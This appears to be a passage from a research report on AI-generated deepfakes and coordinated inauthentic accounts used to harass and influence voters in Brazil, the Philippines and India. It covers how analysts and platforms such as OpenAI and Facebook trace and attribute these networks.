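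The breakdown of who posted what is the most useful part for studying deniability. Official campaign accounts published about 225 of the 920 posts (24.5%). Lupa classed 554 of the posts as deepfakes, meaning that they made a real person appear to say or do something that never happened. Candidates and parties posted only 29 of these, and ordinary users, including anonymous accounts, posted the other 525. Campaigns therefore posted about half of the milder AI content and about 5% of the deepfakes.

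The predominance of ordinary users could reflect delegation by candidates. Brazil's Superior Electoral Court bans deceptive deepfakes in campaign material, and the penalty can be loss of the candidacy or the seat, so a candidate has good reason to leave them to others. But the figures would look the same if campaigns followed the rules and millions of their supporters did not. Farrugia sees the predominance of ordinary users as an enforcement problem, because it is hard to identify the people behind anonymous accounts. Campaigns were not especially careful about the lesser rule on labelling, since 75 of the 549 unlabelled posts came from candidates or parties.

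The figures also include posts that weren't abusive. Of the 920 posts, 45% promoted a candidacy, about a quarter attacked a candidate or someone else, and a similar share were humour or satire. Lula appeared in 379 posts, 34% of which attacked his candidacy. Flávio Bolsonaro appeared in 190, 40% of which favoured him. Lula was the sitting president, and sitting presidents attract attacks in any election, so the difference can't be attributed to the Bolsonaro camp alone. The Observatório IA nas Eleições, a monitoring group, found that Flávio and his party were the leading political users of deepfakes before the official campaign (Motta, 2026, *Flávio e PL lideram uso político de deepfakes na pré-campanha, revela levantamento*). But deepfakes can flatter as well as insult, so this ranking doesn't measure who produced the most abuse.

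The 2026 numbers include almost nothing about women. Bezerra breaks them down by purpose, type of account and the politicians shown most often, who were two men. Costa and Carvalho (2026) instead use cases of individual Brazilian legislators to study deepfakes as political violence based on gender and race, and conclude that the attacks are systematic and rarely punished. Neither these case studies nor a count dominated by two presidential candidates can show how many women candidates face such attacks.

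### Relatives of drug war victims in the Philippines

The Philippine evidence consists mostly of testimony from targets. Bulatlat's *Women human rights defenders face rising tech-assisted violence* (2026) covers relatives of people killed in Rodrigo Duterte's war on drugs who have publicly supported the case against him at the International Criminal Court. One is Sheerah Escudero, whose brother Ephraim was killed. Around the time of the court's hearing on whether to confirm the charges, posts said that he had deserved to die and that she was being paid to appear in the media.

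A pro-Duterte vlogger, Cathy Binag, posted a fabricated picture of Escudero, another bereaved relative and a campaign coordinator with expensive handbags in The Hague. The post drew more than 100,000 engagements and is no longer available. The broadcaster One News flagged the picture as fake. Bulatlat does not report how the picture was made, so it may or may not be AI-generated, and does not include a reply from Binag.

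Duterte is the obvious beneficiary, since the picture discredits people who want him convicted. Binag supports him publicly and, like many of the vloggers in Laoag, may have needed no instructions. She could also have found the picture elsewhere. A campaign network that supports the families says it has documented "coordinated inauthentic behaviour" against them, a term it borrowed from Meta, which has not made that finding itself. The women noticed that the messages are repetitive, often come from new or locked profiles, and increase after media interviews. Those are reasonable grounds for suspicion, though real supporters also react to interviews.

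Escudero said that many more families would have come forward in a different environment. If she is right, the abuse kept other families silent, and no collection of posts can measure this because those families never became targets. She also reported two fake accounts in her name, and Meta replied that the profile did not break its rules.

In 2026, the Foundation for Media Alternatives, a Philippine digital rights group, published a wider study of technology-related violence against women and young people, including blackmail by private individuals. Bulatlat reports that online sexual harassment and public shaming occurred in 37% of the cases the study documented, and that some involved manipulated videos. Because the 37% is a share of documented cases, it doesn't show what proportion of Filipino women experience such abuse or how common political harassment is.

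### Fake protesters made to sell pornography

*Sexualised AI Fakes Replace Real CJP Protesters And Draw Ridicule* (Jaisanker, 2026), also written for BOOM, investigates a case from India in the summer of 2026. The case shows that a collection can badly mislead anyone who infers a political author from an abusive post.

On 20 July, police cracked down on a demonstration by the Cockroach Janta Party (CJP), a protest movement, at Jantar Mantar, Delhi's usual place for protests. Around the same time, a woman in a white saree and a low-cut blue blouse began to appear on Instagram, speaking to reporters at the protest. Right-wing accounts held her up as an example of the "kind of people" who attended. One X user called the event "a body exhibition", and another questioned the woman's upbringing and insulted her parents.

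The woman did not exist. BOOM found at least six different AI-generated women in the same outfit, each with a face grafted onto real footage of someone at the protest. It traced the original images, and a verification tool from OpenAI identified the fakes as synthetic. The most popular video, posted by @divyankaha, had more than 24.4 million views. That is nearly as many as the 24.5 million recorded views for all 1,326 posts in the Center's collection, although the Center's figure includes hardly any views from Instagram.

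The accounts behind the AI-generated women posed as supporters of the protest. @divyankaha's caption was "Speaking about politics, won't ruin your aesthetic", and its profile linked to a page selling "exclusive" and "unseen" pornographic content. A second account, @sirfseerat, claimed that its character was among the 70 supporters the Delhi police had detained. Its profile led to a Telegram group where users paid to see more images. On 23 July the character appeared in the group leaning against a police van, wearing the same outfit as Rhiya Ahir, a real model who had blocked a van in Mumbai to free detained protesters.

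Before the protests, the same account had used the football World Cup to attract attention, which is the best evidence that the motive was money. An operator working for the protesters' opponents would have had little reason to build a character around football first, or to send viewers to a paid Telegram group. Somebody may also have paid these accounts to embarrass the movement, but nothing BOOM found suggests it, and the pornography business explains everything they did. The accounts had not responded to BOOM's questions when it published.

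According to BOOM, BJP supporters and other right-wing accounts then harassed several of the real young women who had taken part, publishing their personal details. Deccan Chronicle's *Model Alleges Online Abuse, Deepfakes After Mumbai Protest* reports that Ahir, 27, filed a police complaint alleging deepfake videos, manipulated photographs, threats and coordinated trolling. She submitted screenshots and web addresses as evidence. Her complaint doesn't establish that the people who made the fake protesters also made the alleged deepfakes of her.

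The government and the BJP benefited because talk about a blouse drew attention away from the police action. But the operators were selling pornography, and the right-wing users who acted as intermediaries may have believed that the woman was real. BOOM names no politician who ordered, paid for or shared the videos, so there is no political involvement to grade on Nyst and Monaco's scale.

Neither of the usual ways of collecting abuse would have captured this chain properly. Monitoring known hate accounts would have found only the last step, the mocking posts on X, and a researcher might well have recorded them as a partisan deepfake. A search for AI-generated content would have found what looked like propaganda supporting the protest. BOOM understood the case because it followed the links in the accounts' profiles to the pages that took the money.

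## Tracing coordination from outside the platforms

BOOM's reporters could explain the fake protesters because the accounts' profiles led to the pages that took the money. Fan pages and troll accounts rarely contain such direct links, so analysts look for signs that accounts are working together, without access to the log-ins, phone numbers and payment details that platforms hold. Nimmo and Hutchins (2023), in *Phase-based Tactical Analysis of Online Operations*, a framework based on the work of Meta's investigators, note that platforms usually have a more consistent view of an operation's infrastructure, while outside researchers can follow its behaviour across several platforms.

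### How analysts link accounts

Suppose that four fan pages post the invented clip of the journalist counting cash. An analyst might work through these steps:

1. Find the earliest post. The analyst searches each platform for the clip, saves copies and sorts them by time. The earliest visible post may not be the first, because pages delete things and most WhatsApp groups are closed to outsiders.
2. Compare the files. A digital fingerprint matches only exact copies, and platforms usually compress uploads, so the analyst also compares length, cropping and watermarks. A page with a sharper copy than any other public one probably got it from the maker or someone close to the maker.
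3. Compare the timing over many posts. Two pages posting the same clip within minutes could be a coincidence, but if it happens thirty times it almost certainly isn't.
4. Compare the style. Similar faces, lighting and captions may come from the same prompt. This is weak evidence, because a popular AI tool makes unrelated people's videos look alike.
5. Check each page's history. Facebook shows when someone created a page, its former names and often the countries its administrators are in. The country helps more against foreign operations than domestic ones, since the governor's hired firm and real fans live in the same place.
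6. Search for the profile photos. A reverse image search may show that two "supporters" use the same stolen picture. AI-generated faces defeat this check, because a new face has no earlier copy to find.

A match can have three explanations. The accounts may be coordinated, meaning that one operator runs them or several people follow a shared plan. Separate pages may get their material from a common supplier, such as a freelance editor or a Telegram channel. Or one page may simply copy another. Each explanation tends to leave different traces:

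| Trace | Coordination | Common supplier | Copying |
|---|---|---|---|
| Order of posting | Varies, often with gaps of minutes | Varies, with longer gaps | One page nearly always comes second |
| File quality | Equally good on every page | Equally good on every page | Later copies are worse or carry another page's mark |
| Accounts that boost the posts | The same on every page | Mostly different | Mostly different |

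Analysts compare accounts with one another because a single account may look ordinary. *Behavior Change as a Signal for Identifying Social Media Manipulation* (2026) compares 1,140 coordinated bots with 1,140 people. The bots' actions varied about as much as the people's did, but the bots resembled each other closely, which distinguished them from the people.

But two people who post hundreds of times about the same election will share many hashtags even if they have never been in contact. *A null model to detect coordinated online behavior* (Silva, Pote and colleagues, 2026) describes a way to allow for this. The method lists the hashtags, links and reposts that each account shared and gives rare items more weight. An item's weight is ln(1 + N/n), where N is the number of accounts and n is the number that used the item. Among 1,000 accounts, a hashtag that 500 of them used has a weight of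 about 1.1, and one that only 10 used has a weight of about 4.6. The method then uses these weights to score the similarity of each pair of accounts, from 0 for nothing in common to 1 for the same items in the same proportions.

They then simulate assigning the same items to accounts at random, with busy accounts still getting more items and popular items still going to more accounts. In data from a Cuban operation, two pairs of accounts each had a similarity of about 0.74. Random assignment produced a score that high in fewer than 1% of trials for the less active pair, but in more than 90% for the busier pair. Treating every score above 0.7 as suspicious would therefore have flagged the busier pair without good evidence.

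Silva and colleagues tested the method on nine operations that a platform had already identified. They measured how often it ranked an account from the operation as more suspicious than an ordinary one, so guessing would score 0.5. The best version averaged about 0.75, but it scored 1.0 on a Venezuelan operation and 0.34, worse than guessing, on an Iranian one. The method ignores accounts with fewer than ten relevant posts, which would exclude many throwaway troll accounts. It also corrects only for activity and popularity, so fans who follow the same party channel and share the same rare slogans could look coordinated even if nobody is directing them.

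### Two networks under the same posts

DFRLab's *Two coordinated networks, one domestic, one foreign* (June 2026) is a good example of what researchers can find from outside the platforms. It describes two groups of fake Facebook profiles that left formulaic comments and AI-generated images under the same posts by left-wing Filipino activists. One group accused the activists of working for the communist insurgency, a practice Filipinos call red-tagging, which often precedes harassment or physical violence. The other used the activists' pages to attack President Marcos and promote Vice President Sara Duterte.

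The red-tagging network, which DFRLab calls state-aligned, targeted 27 pages belonging to student groups, unions, women's organisations, legal left-wing parties and individual activists. Many of the attacks followed a clash on 19 April 2026 in which soldiers killed two university students and other people. The army says all the dead were rebel fighters, while student groups say the two students were civilians.

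Many of the attacking profiles were locked or nearly empty, but some showed the pages they liked, and the same six pages kept appearing. One was called "UPLB Perspective Exposed", after the student newspaper at the University of the Philippines Los Baños. DFRLab acknowledges that shared likes alone would be a weak signal. But all six pages were created between 26 February and 24 April 2026, had similar names and content, and relied on roughly the same profiles to share their posts and paste in comments. DFRLab is confident that the six are connected. Copying or a shared supplier could explain the similar posts, but not why the same obscure profiles boosted every page, unless the supplier also ran those profiles, which would make it the operator.

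The "state-aligned" label rests mainly on the message, which matches the government's campaign against the insurgency. Connecting the pages to a military unit is a separate and harder step. DFRLab assesses with "moderate confidence" that the army's 2nd Civil-Military Operations Battalion, or people affiliated with it, may be connected to the pages or supporting them. It gives five strands of circumstantial evidence:

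- The Facebook page of the battalion's 3rd Company follows two of the network's pages, which had fewer than 200 followers.
- Profiles from the network engaged with pages that present themselves as the 2nd Company's. One of these reposted a page in the network a day after that page became active.
- On 31 October 2025 a group of accounts posted identical text accusing China of paying trolls, and most then went silent. Some profiles that engaged with the six pages follow one of these accounts.
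- The 1st Company's page is one of only 35 followers of another account from that one-day campaign.
- Several accounts that engaged with the network display military pictures or employers. One lists the armed forces as its employer and shows someone wearing a Civil-Military Operations patch.

The follows by company pages are probably the best evidence, because only someone with access to a company's page can make it follow an obscure new account, whereas any admirer of the army can follow a battalion's page. The last strand is the weakest, since anyone can list any employer and other battalions wear almost the same patch. The five strands are also not fully independent, because most of them rely on follows and likes, and the third led DFRLab to the fourth.

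DFRLab says that supporters of the unit may be behind the accounts, or that a contractor may have done the work on the unit's behalf. It does not claim that the armed forces ordered or approved the activity. The study includes no reply from the army. In 2020, Meta, Rappler and DFRLab uncovered an earlier network, linked to the military and police, that attacked the same communist groups. That history makes the new assessment more plausible, but it is not evidence of who runs the new pages.

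DFRLab identified 50 profiles in the other group as part of Spamouflage, a pro-China network that the research firm Graphika first described in 2019 and that Meta attributed to Chinese law enforcement. The 50 profiles used the same hashtags as a wider set of Facebook accounts. Those accounts used the same hashtags and AI-generated images as accounts on X that another research group had already identified. Some profiles had previously posted about drug use in the United States or visa-free travel to China. DFRLab gives no confidence level for the link to Spamouflage and includes no reply from Chinese officials.

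Two of the profiles carried the logo of a Telegram shop that sells Facebook accounts, so the network probably bought some of its profiles there. An analyst who linked accounts only by the shop that sold them would group together unrelated customers.

Sara Duterte gains from the Spamouflage comments, one of which told "Little Marcos" to "die quickly" and called for her to become president. But DFRLab reports nothing that connects her to the network, which also promoted left-wing critics of the government. DFRLab could separate the two networks because it read the comments, whereas a program that grouped accounts by the posts they commented on might well have merged them.

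DFRLab's exposure doesn't seem to have stopped the red-tagging. Bulatlat's *UPLB decries systematic red-tagging of constituents* (2026) reports that in late August, two months after DFRLab published, a page misusing the student newspaper's name was still describing student groups as recruiting grounds for insurgents. That page dates from 4 April, so it is probably one of the six.

### Fan pages that post the same AI content

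*‘Babification, tribute art’* (Allauigan, 2026), an investigation for the Philippine fact-checking site PressOne.PH, examined Facebook pages that have promoted the Dutertes with AI-generated content since Rodrigo Duterte's arrest in March 2025. Most of the content flattered them, and nearly 130 items showed Rodrigo and Sara Duterte as toddlers. The second part, *Soft imagery, alternate realities* (Allauigan, 2026), counts 77 posts of fake tribute art, supposedly made by admirers from materials such as coconut shells. Some items attacked rivals, including a video of a baby Sara Duterte practising witchcraft on a puppet that resembles Marcos.

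There is good evidence of coordination between two of the pages, Duterte News Info and Bagong Pilipinas 2026, which frequently posted identical AI-generated images within minutes of each other. One page could copy the other that quickly once or twice, but doing it regularly would take constant watching or software, so a single operator or a shared schedule is more likely. The second page's name is odd, because "Bagong Pilipinas" is a slogan of the Marcos government. The page's list of former names might show whether it had changed sides or owners.

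Other evidence in the investigation is weaker. On 3 May 2025 Duterte News Info posted a fake piece of "coconut art" that drew 201,000 likes, and three days later Bagong Pilipinas 2026 posted a similar one. Allauigan suggests the pages shared prompts or a store of images, but the first post's popularity gave anyone who saw it a good reason to make their own version. All the baby videos and fake tributes also carried tags such as "Duterte 2028" or green hearts, which any fan might use.

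The pages that PressOne.PH studied include AY GRABE, which has 723,000 followers and made the video of invented students that Senator dela Rosa shared. Its inclusion shows that it produces material similar to the other pages', but PressOne.PH gives no specific evidence that it shares an operator with them.

Some of the pages also had a commercial motive. Duterte News Info and Bagong Pilipinas earned money through Facebook's programme for creators. Another page, Kwentong Bubwit, sold pillows of the baby politicians and made advertisements for a nappy brand. An expert Allauigan interviewed said that such campaigns can prepare voters even without a candidate's involvement. PressOne.PH reports that neither the page owners nor the Dutertes responded.

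Dhruv Rathee, a YouTuber with more than 31 million subscribers, is known for criticising India's Modi government. Adhikari (2026), in *How pro-BJP accounts are using AI videos of Dhruv Rathee*, published by the fact-checking site NewsMeter, found accounts on X and Instagram sharing AI-generated clips in which he appears to praise it. One Instagram fan page posted seven of them. A second, whose profile reads "Fan Page of @narendramodi Ji", had the same videos and an identical-looking feed. A detection tool rated the audio and visuals in every clip as more than 90% likely to be AI-generated or deepfakes.

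Adhikari argues that the clips suggest coordination because they look as if the same AI model made them, but one commercial avatar service can give thousands of customers the same look. The identical feeds are better evidence, because most fans don't duplicate a whole page. One person may run both pages, perhaps to keep one if the other is banned, or the second page may copy the first to gain followers. Posting times could help distinguish these explanations, but Adhikari doesn't give them. The clips do seem to have a common source, but nothing in the article links the fan pages to the BJP beyond their stated loyalty to Modi.

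The closest Brazilian equivalent comes from the fact-checking organisation Aos Fatos. Bortolon (2026), in *Fazendas de IA inflam pauta da extrema direita com 255 perfis*, describes a network of AI content farms that operated through 255 Instagram profiles with far-right themes. The network published more than 1,000 posts, which drew 58 million views. Among other things, the posts supported the Bolsonaro family and attacked the Supreme Court.

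The profiles used collaborative posts to reach each other's followers. Every account on such a post has agreed to appear, as with the joint meme by four of the BJP's state units, so the accounts clearly cooperated rather than just copying each other. But pages often trade joint posts to gain followers, so they could have cooperated without a single operator or a political client.

Correio da Manhã's *IA preparada para convencer o eleitor* (2026) covers a report by a Brazilian institute that works on AI regulation. The institute found that about 5,600 accounts around Flávio Bolsonaro and 5,000 around Lula behaved like "neurobots", its term for AI accounts that imitate people to win votes. It did not say who was responsible. The similar totals might mean that both camps had the same kind of help, or that the method flags a similar number of keen supporters in any large camp.

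### Fake accounts among real influencers

In April 2026 the Philippine Center for Investigative Journalism (PCIJ) published a study of attacks on itself. In February it had re-released a guide to spotting pro-China propaganda as a video, and the Chinese embassy in Manila responded with Facebook posts calling PCIJ a "tool" of the United States. The embassy published one of the posts just before midnight on 25 February. Several well-known pro-Duterte influencers shared it within minutes, and within two hours 107 accounts with a combined following of nearly 3 million had shared it.

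The group Democracy.Net.PH compiled data on more than 640 accounts that engaged with the embassy's posts. Its analysts judged that 219 of them, about a third, had a medium to high likelihood of being fake. The warning signs included names that didn't match the profile's web address, few original photographs, and long silences broken by bursts of activity. Some accounts posted at all hours or only a minute apart.

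PCIJ describes this activity as a coordinated network. The data are better evidence that fake accounts took part than that someone organised the influencers. People who already sympathised with the embassy could have shared its post within minutes without being asked. PCIJ points out that most Filipinos were asleep, but midnight in Manila is early evening in the Gulf states, where many Filipinos work. PCIJ also doesn't compare the post with the embassy's others, so it's unclear whether 107 shares in two hours was unusual.

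Of the 128 accounts that looked most clearly fake, just over 20 had posted comments against the embassy. Either some real people who value their privacy also show the warning signs, or fake accounts from more than one camp joined in. PCIJ was both the target and the investigator, so it deserves credit for publishing a number that complicates its case.

The embassy posted the accusation under its own name, so it can't deny making it. Whether it had anything to do with the fake accounts is still an open question. PCIJ reports no payment or instruction.

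### Automated attribution

Some researchers are trying to build software that can identify a network's sponsor from its behaviour. Cyber Science Lab's *TrollSleuth* analyses how troll accounts interact, which words they use, what emotions they express, and when and through which apps they post. Using Twitter data from four state-sponsored campaigns, it identified the sponsoring state with an F1 score of 95.48%. F1 is the harmonic mean of precision, the share of the software's answers that are right, and recall, the share of the true cases that it finds, so a high score requires both.

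TrollSleuth identifies which of four states known troll accounts belong to, a narrower problem than the one investigators face with a domestic network. A model trained on four labels will normally output one of them for any input, so TrollSleuth would probably attribute a Manila marketing firm's accounts to a foreign government.

Campaigns from different countries also tend to differ in language, time zone and apps, which makes them easier to tell apart. A pro-Marcos network and a pro-Duterte one would post in the same languages at the same hours, and might have hired the same strategist. Training software to separate them would require many examples with known sponsors, but usually nobody has been able to identify the sponsor of a domestic network.

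There is evidence that a detector trained on one campaign can work on others. Saeed, Ali and colleagues (2024), in *Unraveling the Web of Disinformation*, trained a detector on accounts from one Russian operation, and it recognised 24,247 of 25,667 accounts from other campaigns, or about 94%. At worst, it wrongly flagged 11 of 629 ordinary accounts, about 1.75%. But the detector only tests whether an account resembles those in known state operations, and doesn't identify who runs the operation.

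The detector also benefited from habits that a domestic troll network may not share. Some accounts in these campaigns posted through fake apps named "Twitter for Android" with slightly different spacing. Twitter's public data no longer show which app sent a tweet. The study's data end in 2022, before ChatGPT and similar tools were in wide use. When Saeed and colleagues ran the detector on 2,696 accounts that had used one of the fake apps, it flagged 116, but they had no definite proof that any were malicious.

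### Why most flagged accounts may be innocent

Even an accurate detector makes many mistakes when it searches for something rare. Suppose that 2% of the accounts discussing the invented journalist belong to a troll network, and that a detector is right 95% of the time, both about members and about everyone else. Out of 10,000 accounts:

- 200 belong to the network, and the detector flags 190 of them.
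- 9,800 do not belong, and the detector flags 490 of them by mistake.

Only 190 of the 680 flagged accounts, about 28%, are true members. The other 490 may be supporters who post a lot. With the error rates that Saeed and colleagues found, only about 52% of flagged accounts would be true members. PCIJ gives no error rate for its warning signs, so it is hard to say how many of its 219 accounts were fake.

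A second test as accurate as the first would raise the share of true members among flagged accounts from 28% to about 88% if the two tests' errors were independent, but they often aren't. Several tests could wrongly flag a retired supporter who has a locked profile and no photographs and often posts at three in the morning.

Starting with a suspicious group of accounts helps more. If half of the group belongs to a network, 95% of the accounts that the same detector flags will be true members. DFRLab began with profiles that were leaving formulaic comments on activists' pages, which is much less error-prone than scanning everyone who mentions a politician. A published list of "trolls" that is mostly wrong also harms real critics, because it gives a politician an excuse to dismiss them as fake.

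### Where the trail ends

Nimmo and Hutchins limit their framework to what investigators can observe or demonstrate with high confidence, and leave out what they can only guess at, such as an operation's strategic goal. If analysts applied the same rule to sponsors, they would rarely name one. Evidence from outside the platforms usually leads no further than the operator, and often doesn't identify even the operator. PressOne.PH and NewsMeter found groups of pages but not the people who run them.

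DFRLab went further than either but left open who ran the pages. The follows and likes it could see don't settle the question. If soldiers ran the pages as part of their job, the Philippine state itself carried out the harassment. If a contractor ran them on the battalion's instructions, the state directed it. If admirers of the army ran them, the state may have done nothing.

Facebook's rules could sometimes help outsiders identify who runs a page. Ilahad, a page that the same profiles promoted, once ran an advertisement against a student group without declaring it as political, and Facebook took it down. DFRLab notes that a correct declaration would have made the operator's identity public, but the operator stayed anonymous by breaking the rule. Meta has also recently hidden information about who shares posts, which makes it harder for researchers to follow abusive content. But Facebook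 pays the two Duterte pages for their posts, so Meta presumably knows where the money goes.

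## Records held by platforms and AI companies

Platforms and AI companies hold payment details and many other records that outsiders cannot see. They have used these records to name a marketing firm, a campaign strategist and the offices of several politicians, but no company showed in any of these cases that a politician had given an order.

### What the companies can see

After Facebook removed a Brazilian network in July 2020, a request filed in the Brazilian Senate sought the creation, connection and access records of every account for a congressional inquiry. Such records can show when someone opened an account, when they logged in and which IP addresses they used. The table shows how the main kinds of company record would apply to the invented governor.

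| Record | What it might show | Another explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Log-ins and devices | Sixty "supporters" use one office connection | Colleagues or neighbours share the connection |
| Administrator roles | An employee of the marketing firm manages the fan page | The employee runs the page as a hobby |
| Payment details | The donor's company paid for the page's advertisements | The donor acted without telling the governor |
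| Prompts and outputs | The editor asked an AI tool for a video of the journalist counting cash | The editor had no client |

Facebook's investigators look for many accounts that log in from one device and then do the same things, according to ThePrint's *Facebook didn’t act on fake accounts ‘tied’ to BJP MP, alleges ex-employee*. Groups of accounts active only during weekday office hours are another warning sign. Sophie Zhang, a former Facebook data scientist, told ThePrint that this pattern could point to an IT cell, because paid staff resist working at odd times.

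AI companies can also see what a user asked for. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2025) describes an operation, probably from China, that targeted the Pakistani activist Mahrang Baloch. A TikTok account posted a video falsely accusing her of appearing in a pornographic film, and the operators used ChatGPT to write shocked comments on it. OpenAI counted 220 comments in its records, while TikTok displayed 199 under the video. An outsider could have suspected that the comments were fake, but OpenAI could match them to the accounts that had requested them.

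The same operators had ChatGPT draft a performance review describing how they set up and ran the operation, and what they wrote closely matched the accounts' behaviour on social media. But a prompt doesn't prove that what the user typed is true. One user claimed to work for the Chinese Propaganda Department, and OpenAI says it has no independent evidence for this. In the governor's case, an editor might type "this is for the governor's office" because a boss had said so, or to sound important.

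### Operation "High Five"

OpenAI's clearest Philippine case concerns a commercial firm. On 5 June 2025 the company announced that it had banned ChatGPT accounts connected to Comm&Sense Inc, a public relations and marketing company in Makati, part of Metro Manila. The users had produced large numbers of short comments about Philippine politics in English and Taglish, a mixture of Tagalog and English. They worked in three stages:

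1. They used ChatGPT to analyse social media posts about political events, especially those involving President Marcos, and to suggest themes for replies.
2. They asked for batches of comments on each theme, usually no more than ten words long.
3. They generated sales pitches and statistical analyses of the operation, probably for what OpenAI calls its "presumed current client" and for future ones.

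In the pitches, the operators said they had created five TikTok channels to promote Marcos's agenda. OpenAI found the channels, which had started posting in mid-February 2025, when the midterm election campaign began. All five posted the same videos with different captions. Dozens of other TikTok accounts then replied with comments written by ChatGPT. These accounts posted no videos, followed nobody and typically had ten followers or fewer. On Facebook, the operators commented on mainstream news reports from accounts that mostly had no friends and were probably created in December 2024.

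Most of the comments praised Marcos or criticised Vice President Sara Duterte. Some called Duterte "Princess Fiona", after the ogre princess in the *Shrek* films. Memes making the same joke had circulated for years, according to Beltran in *Pro-Marcos Jnr Philippines-originated ChatGPT accounts banned over AI misuse*. This mockery is mild compared with the threats journalists and activists receive, but the method would work just as well for abuse, since only the themes would need to change.

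The operation's comments attracted almost no attention. OpenAI counted at least thousands of them across the two platforms, but none of those it found online received more than nine likes, replies or shares, and most received none. The operators wrote in their prompts that they wanted to flood Facebook comment sections. They generated several hundred comments for one report by the broadcaster ABS-CBN that drew about 23,000, so their share was a few per cent at most. The TikTok channels did better, with 6,000 to 12,000 followers each. Their most popular video had more than a million views, while others had fewer than 100. OpenAI advises caution with these figures because so much of the commenting was fake.

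The pitches are strong evidence of a commercial operation, because someone posting their own opinions has no reason to write sales material about them. The accounts also produced ordinary marketing copy, as a firm with several clients would. There is much less evidence about who paid. Marcos was the obvious beneficiary, but OpenAI names no client. The president's office, a party, an allied candidate or a businessperson seeking favour could all have wanted such a service. Comm&Sense may even have built the channels at its own expense to show to customers, in which case there was no sponsor yet. The wording of the pitches might help show whether anyone paid and who it was, but OpenAI published only a summary of them.

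The Philippine Daily Inquirer contacted Comm&Sense but had received no reply when it published *OpenAI bans Philippine users behind pro-government drive* (Cabalza, 2025) on 10 June. The article includes no response from the president's office. OpenAI's separate web page on the case, *Operation “High Five”* (2025), also does not name the client. OpenAI believes the same operators tried several times to return after the ban.

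### Measuring reach with the Breakout Scale

OpenAI placed High Five in Category 2 of the Breakout Scale, a six-step measure of how far an influence operation spreads. Nimmo designed the scale, described in *The Breakout Scale* (2020), for investigators who need to compare operations that are still running. Nimmo argues that investigators cannot directly measure changes in opinion at that stage, but can see whether a message has reached new communities. A "breakout" happens when people outside the community where the operators planted a message begin to repeat it.

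| Category | What happens | The clip of the journalist |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | The message stays in one community on one platform | Only the governor's fans on Facebook share it |
| 2 | It breaks out on one platform, or appears on several without breaking out | The firm also posts it on TikTok, where nobody picks it up |
| 3 | It breaks out on several platforms | People with no interest in the governor share it on Facebook and TikTok |
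| 4 | Mainstream media report it | A television station shows it |
| 5 | A celebrity or politician repeats it | A senator shares it |
| 6 | It leads to a policy response or other concrete action, or includes a call for violence | The newspaper suspends the journalist, or a caption urges people to attack them |

High Five was in Category 2 because it used two platforms and few real people seem to have shared its comments. Nimmo notes that an operation can later move to a higher or lower category.

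The scale is a poor guide to harassment because a message can do serious harm without spreading. If the governor's fans sent a journalist 500 obscene messages, the campaign might stay in Category 1, as long as none called for violence. *Towards A New Toolkit for Measuring AI-Enabled Influence Operations* makes the related criticism that the scale suits operations that want to go viral but not those that try to build relationships or join a community. It cites an operation that Anthropic exposed in April 2025, in which operators used the company's Claude model to run fake personas promoting political narratives for paying clients.

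Category 5 is also hard to apply to deniable amplification chains, because Nimmo has in mind a prominent person unaffiliated with the operation. Senator dela Rosa's post of the AI-generated students would count as a breakout if he had no connection with the page that made the video, and nobody has shown that he had one. But if a politician secretly paid for a clip and then shared it, the operation would be distributing its own material, and investigators who didn't know about the payment would overestimate the operation's success.

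### A Chinese operation against Marcos

OpenAI's *Operation “Nine–emdash Line”* (October 2025) covers a small group of ChatGPT accounts "potentially affiliated" with a covert operation that originated in China and attacked the president whom High Five had praised. The name refers to the nine-dash line, which marks China's claims in the South China Sea, and to the long dashes in the generated posts. The operators posted mostly on X and also wrote derogatory comments about Hong Kong's pro-democracy activists.

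Many of their posts said that Marcos had been caught using drugs or had manipulated elections. The drug allegation came with a video that the Philippine government had already denounced as a deepfake or digitally altered. OpenAI found that its models had generated the posts but not the video. Its records could therefore identify the accounts that requested the text, but not who made the video, which was the more damaging part of the attack.

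OpenAI again chose Category 2, since most posts received little or no engagement and the only replies often came from the operators' own accounts. It named no organisation as responsible, although it had named a company in High Five. The accounts on X resembled Spamouflage, the pro-China network whose fake profiles DFRLab later found under Filipino activists' posts, but OpenAI found no technical link. OpenAI's *“Tech and Tariffs” Campaign* (2026) reported that an X account from another operation, probably also Chinese, had shared the same images of Marcos, but said this overlap was not enough to establish a connection. Sara Duterte may gain from attacks on Marcos, but OpenAI reports nothing connecting any Philippine politician with the operation. It includes no reply from Chinese officials.

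The news site Philstar.com independently found some of the network's X accounts, which had kept posting after OpenAI banned the ChatGPT users. This supports OpenAI's description of the network, though not its view that the operators were Chinese. It also shows that a ban by an AI company can do little on its own, because the operators kept their social media accounts and could write posts themselves or with another tool.

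### Facebook's removals in the Philippines and Brazil

Facebook was naming the people behind domestic networks before ChatGPT existed. Nathaniel Gleicher, then its head of security policy, announced the removal of one network in the Philippines in March 2019 (*Removing Coordinated Inauthentic Behavior From the Philippines*) and another in Brazil in July 2020 (*Removing Coordinated Inauthentic Behavior*).

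| | Philippines, March 2019 | Brazil, July 2020 |
|---|---|---|
| Facebook accounts | 68 | 33 |
| Pages | 67 | 14 |
| Groups | 40 | 1 |
| Instagram accounts | 25 | 37 |
| Accounts following the pages | About 3.6 million | About 883,000 |
| Accounts in the groups | About 1.8 million | About 350 |
| Accounts following on Instagram | About 5,300 | About 918,000 |
| Spending on advertisements | About $59,000 | About $1,500 |

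Some reports give higher totals for Brazil because they use figures that Facebook later corrected. CNN's *Facebook shuts down network of fake accounts* (2020) gives the 35 Facebook accounts and 38 Instagram accounts that Facebook first announced. Two weeks later, Facebook corrected its figures, reducing the overall total from 88 to 85.

Facebook linked the Philippine network to Nic Gabunada, a former advertising executive who said he had managed Rodrigo Duterte's online campaign in 2016. The Star's *Facebook removes online network in Philippines over ‘inauthentic behaviour’* (2019) called it an "unusual step" to link a network to a businessman. The posts covered local politics, the coming elections and alleged misconduct by opponents. *Nic Gabunada’s amazing social media network* (Tordesillas, 2019) reports that the research firm Graphika found that 46.2% of the pages shared content explicitly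 supporting Duterte, and that a second category, 27.7%, shared news articles favourable to his government.

Gabunada denied organising the network or deceiving the public. GMA News' *Pro-Duterte blogger denies organizing Facebook accounts ‘used to mislead’* reports him saying he had belonged to the groups because of his part in the 2016 campaign. In a statement reported by the Philippine News Agency, he said Facebook had singled him out for supporting Duterte and he suspected it wanted to hurt the president's candidates. Duterte's spokesperson, Salvador Panelo, said the president "doesn't know anything about it", according to the Inquirer's *Palace*.

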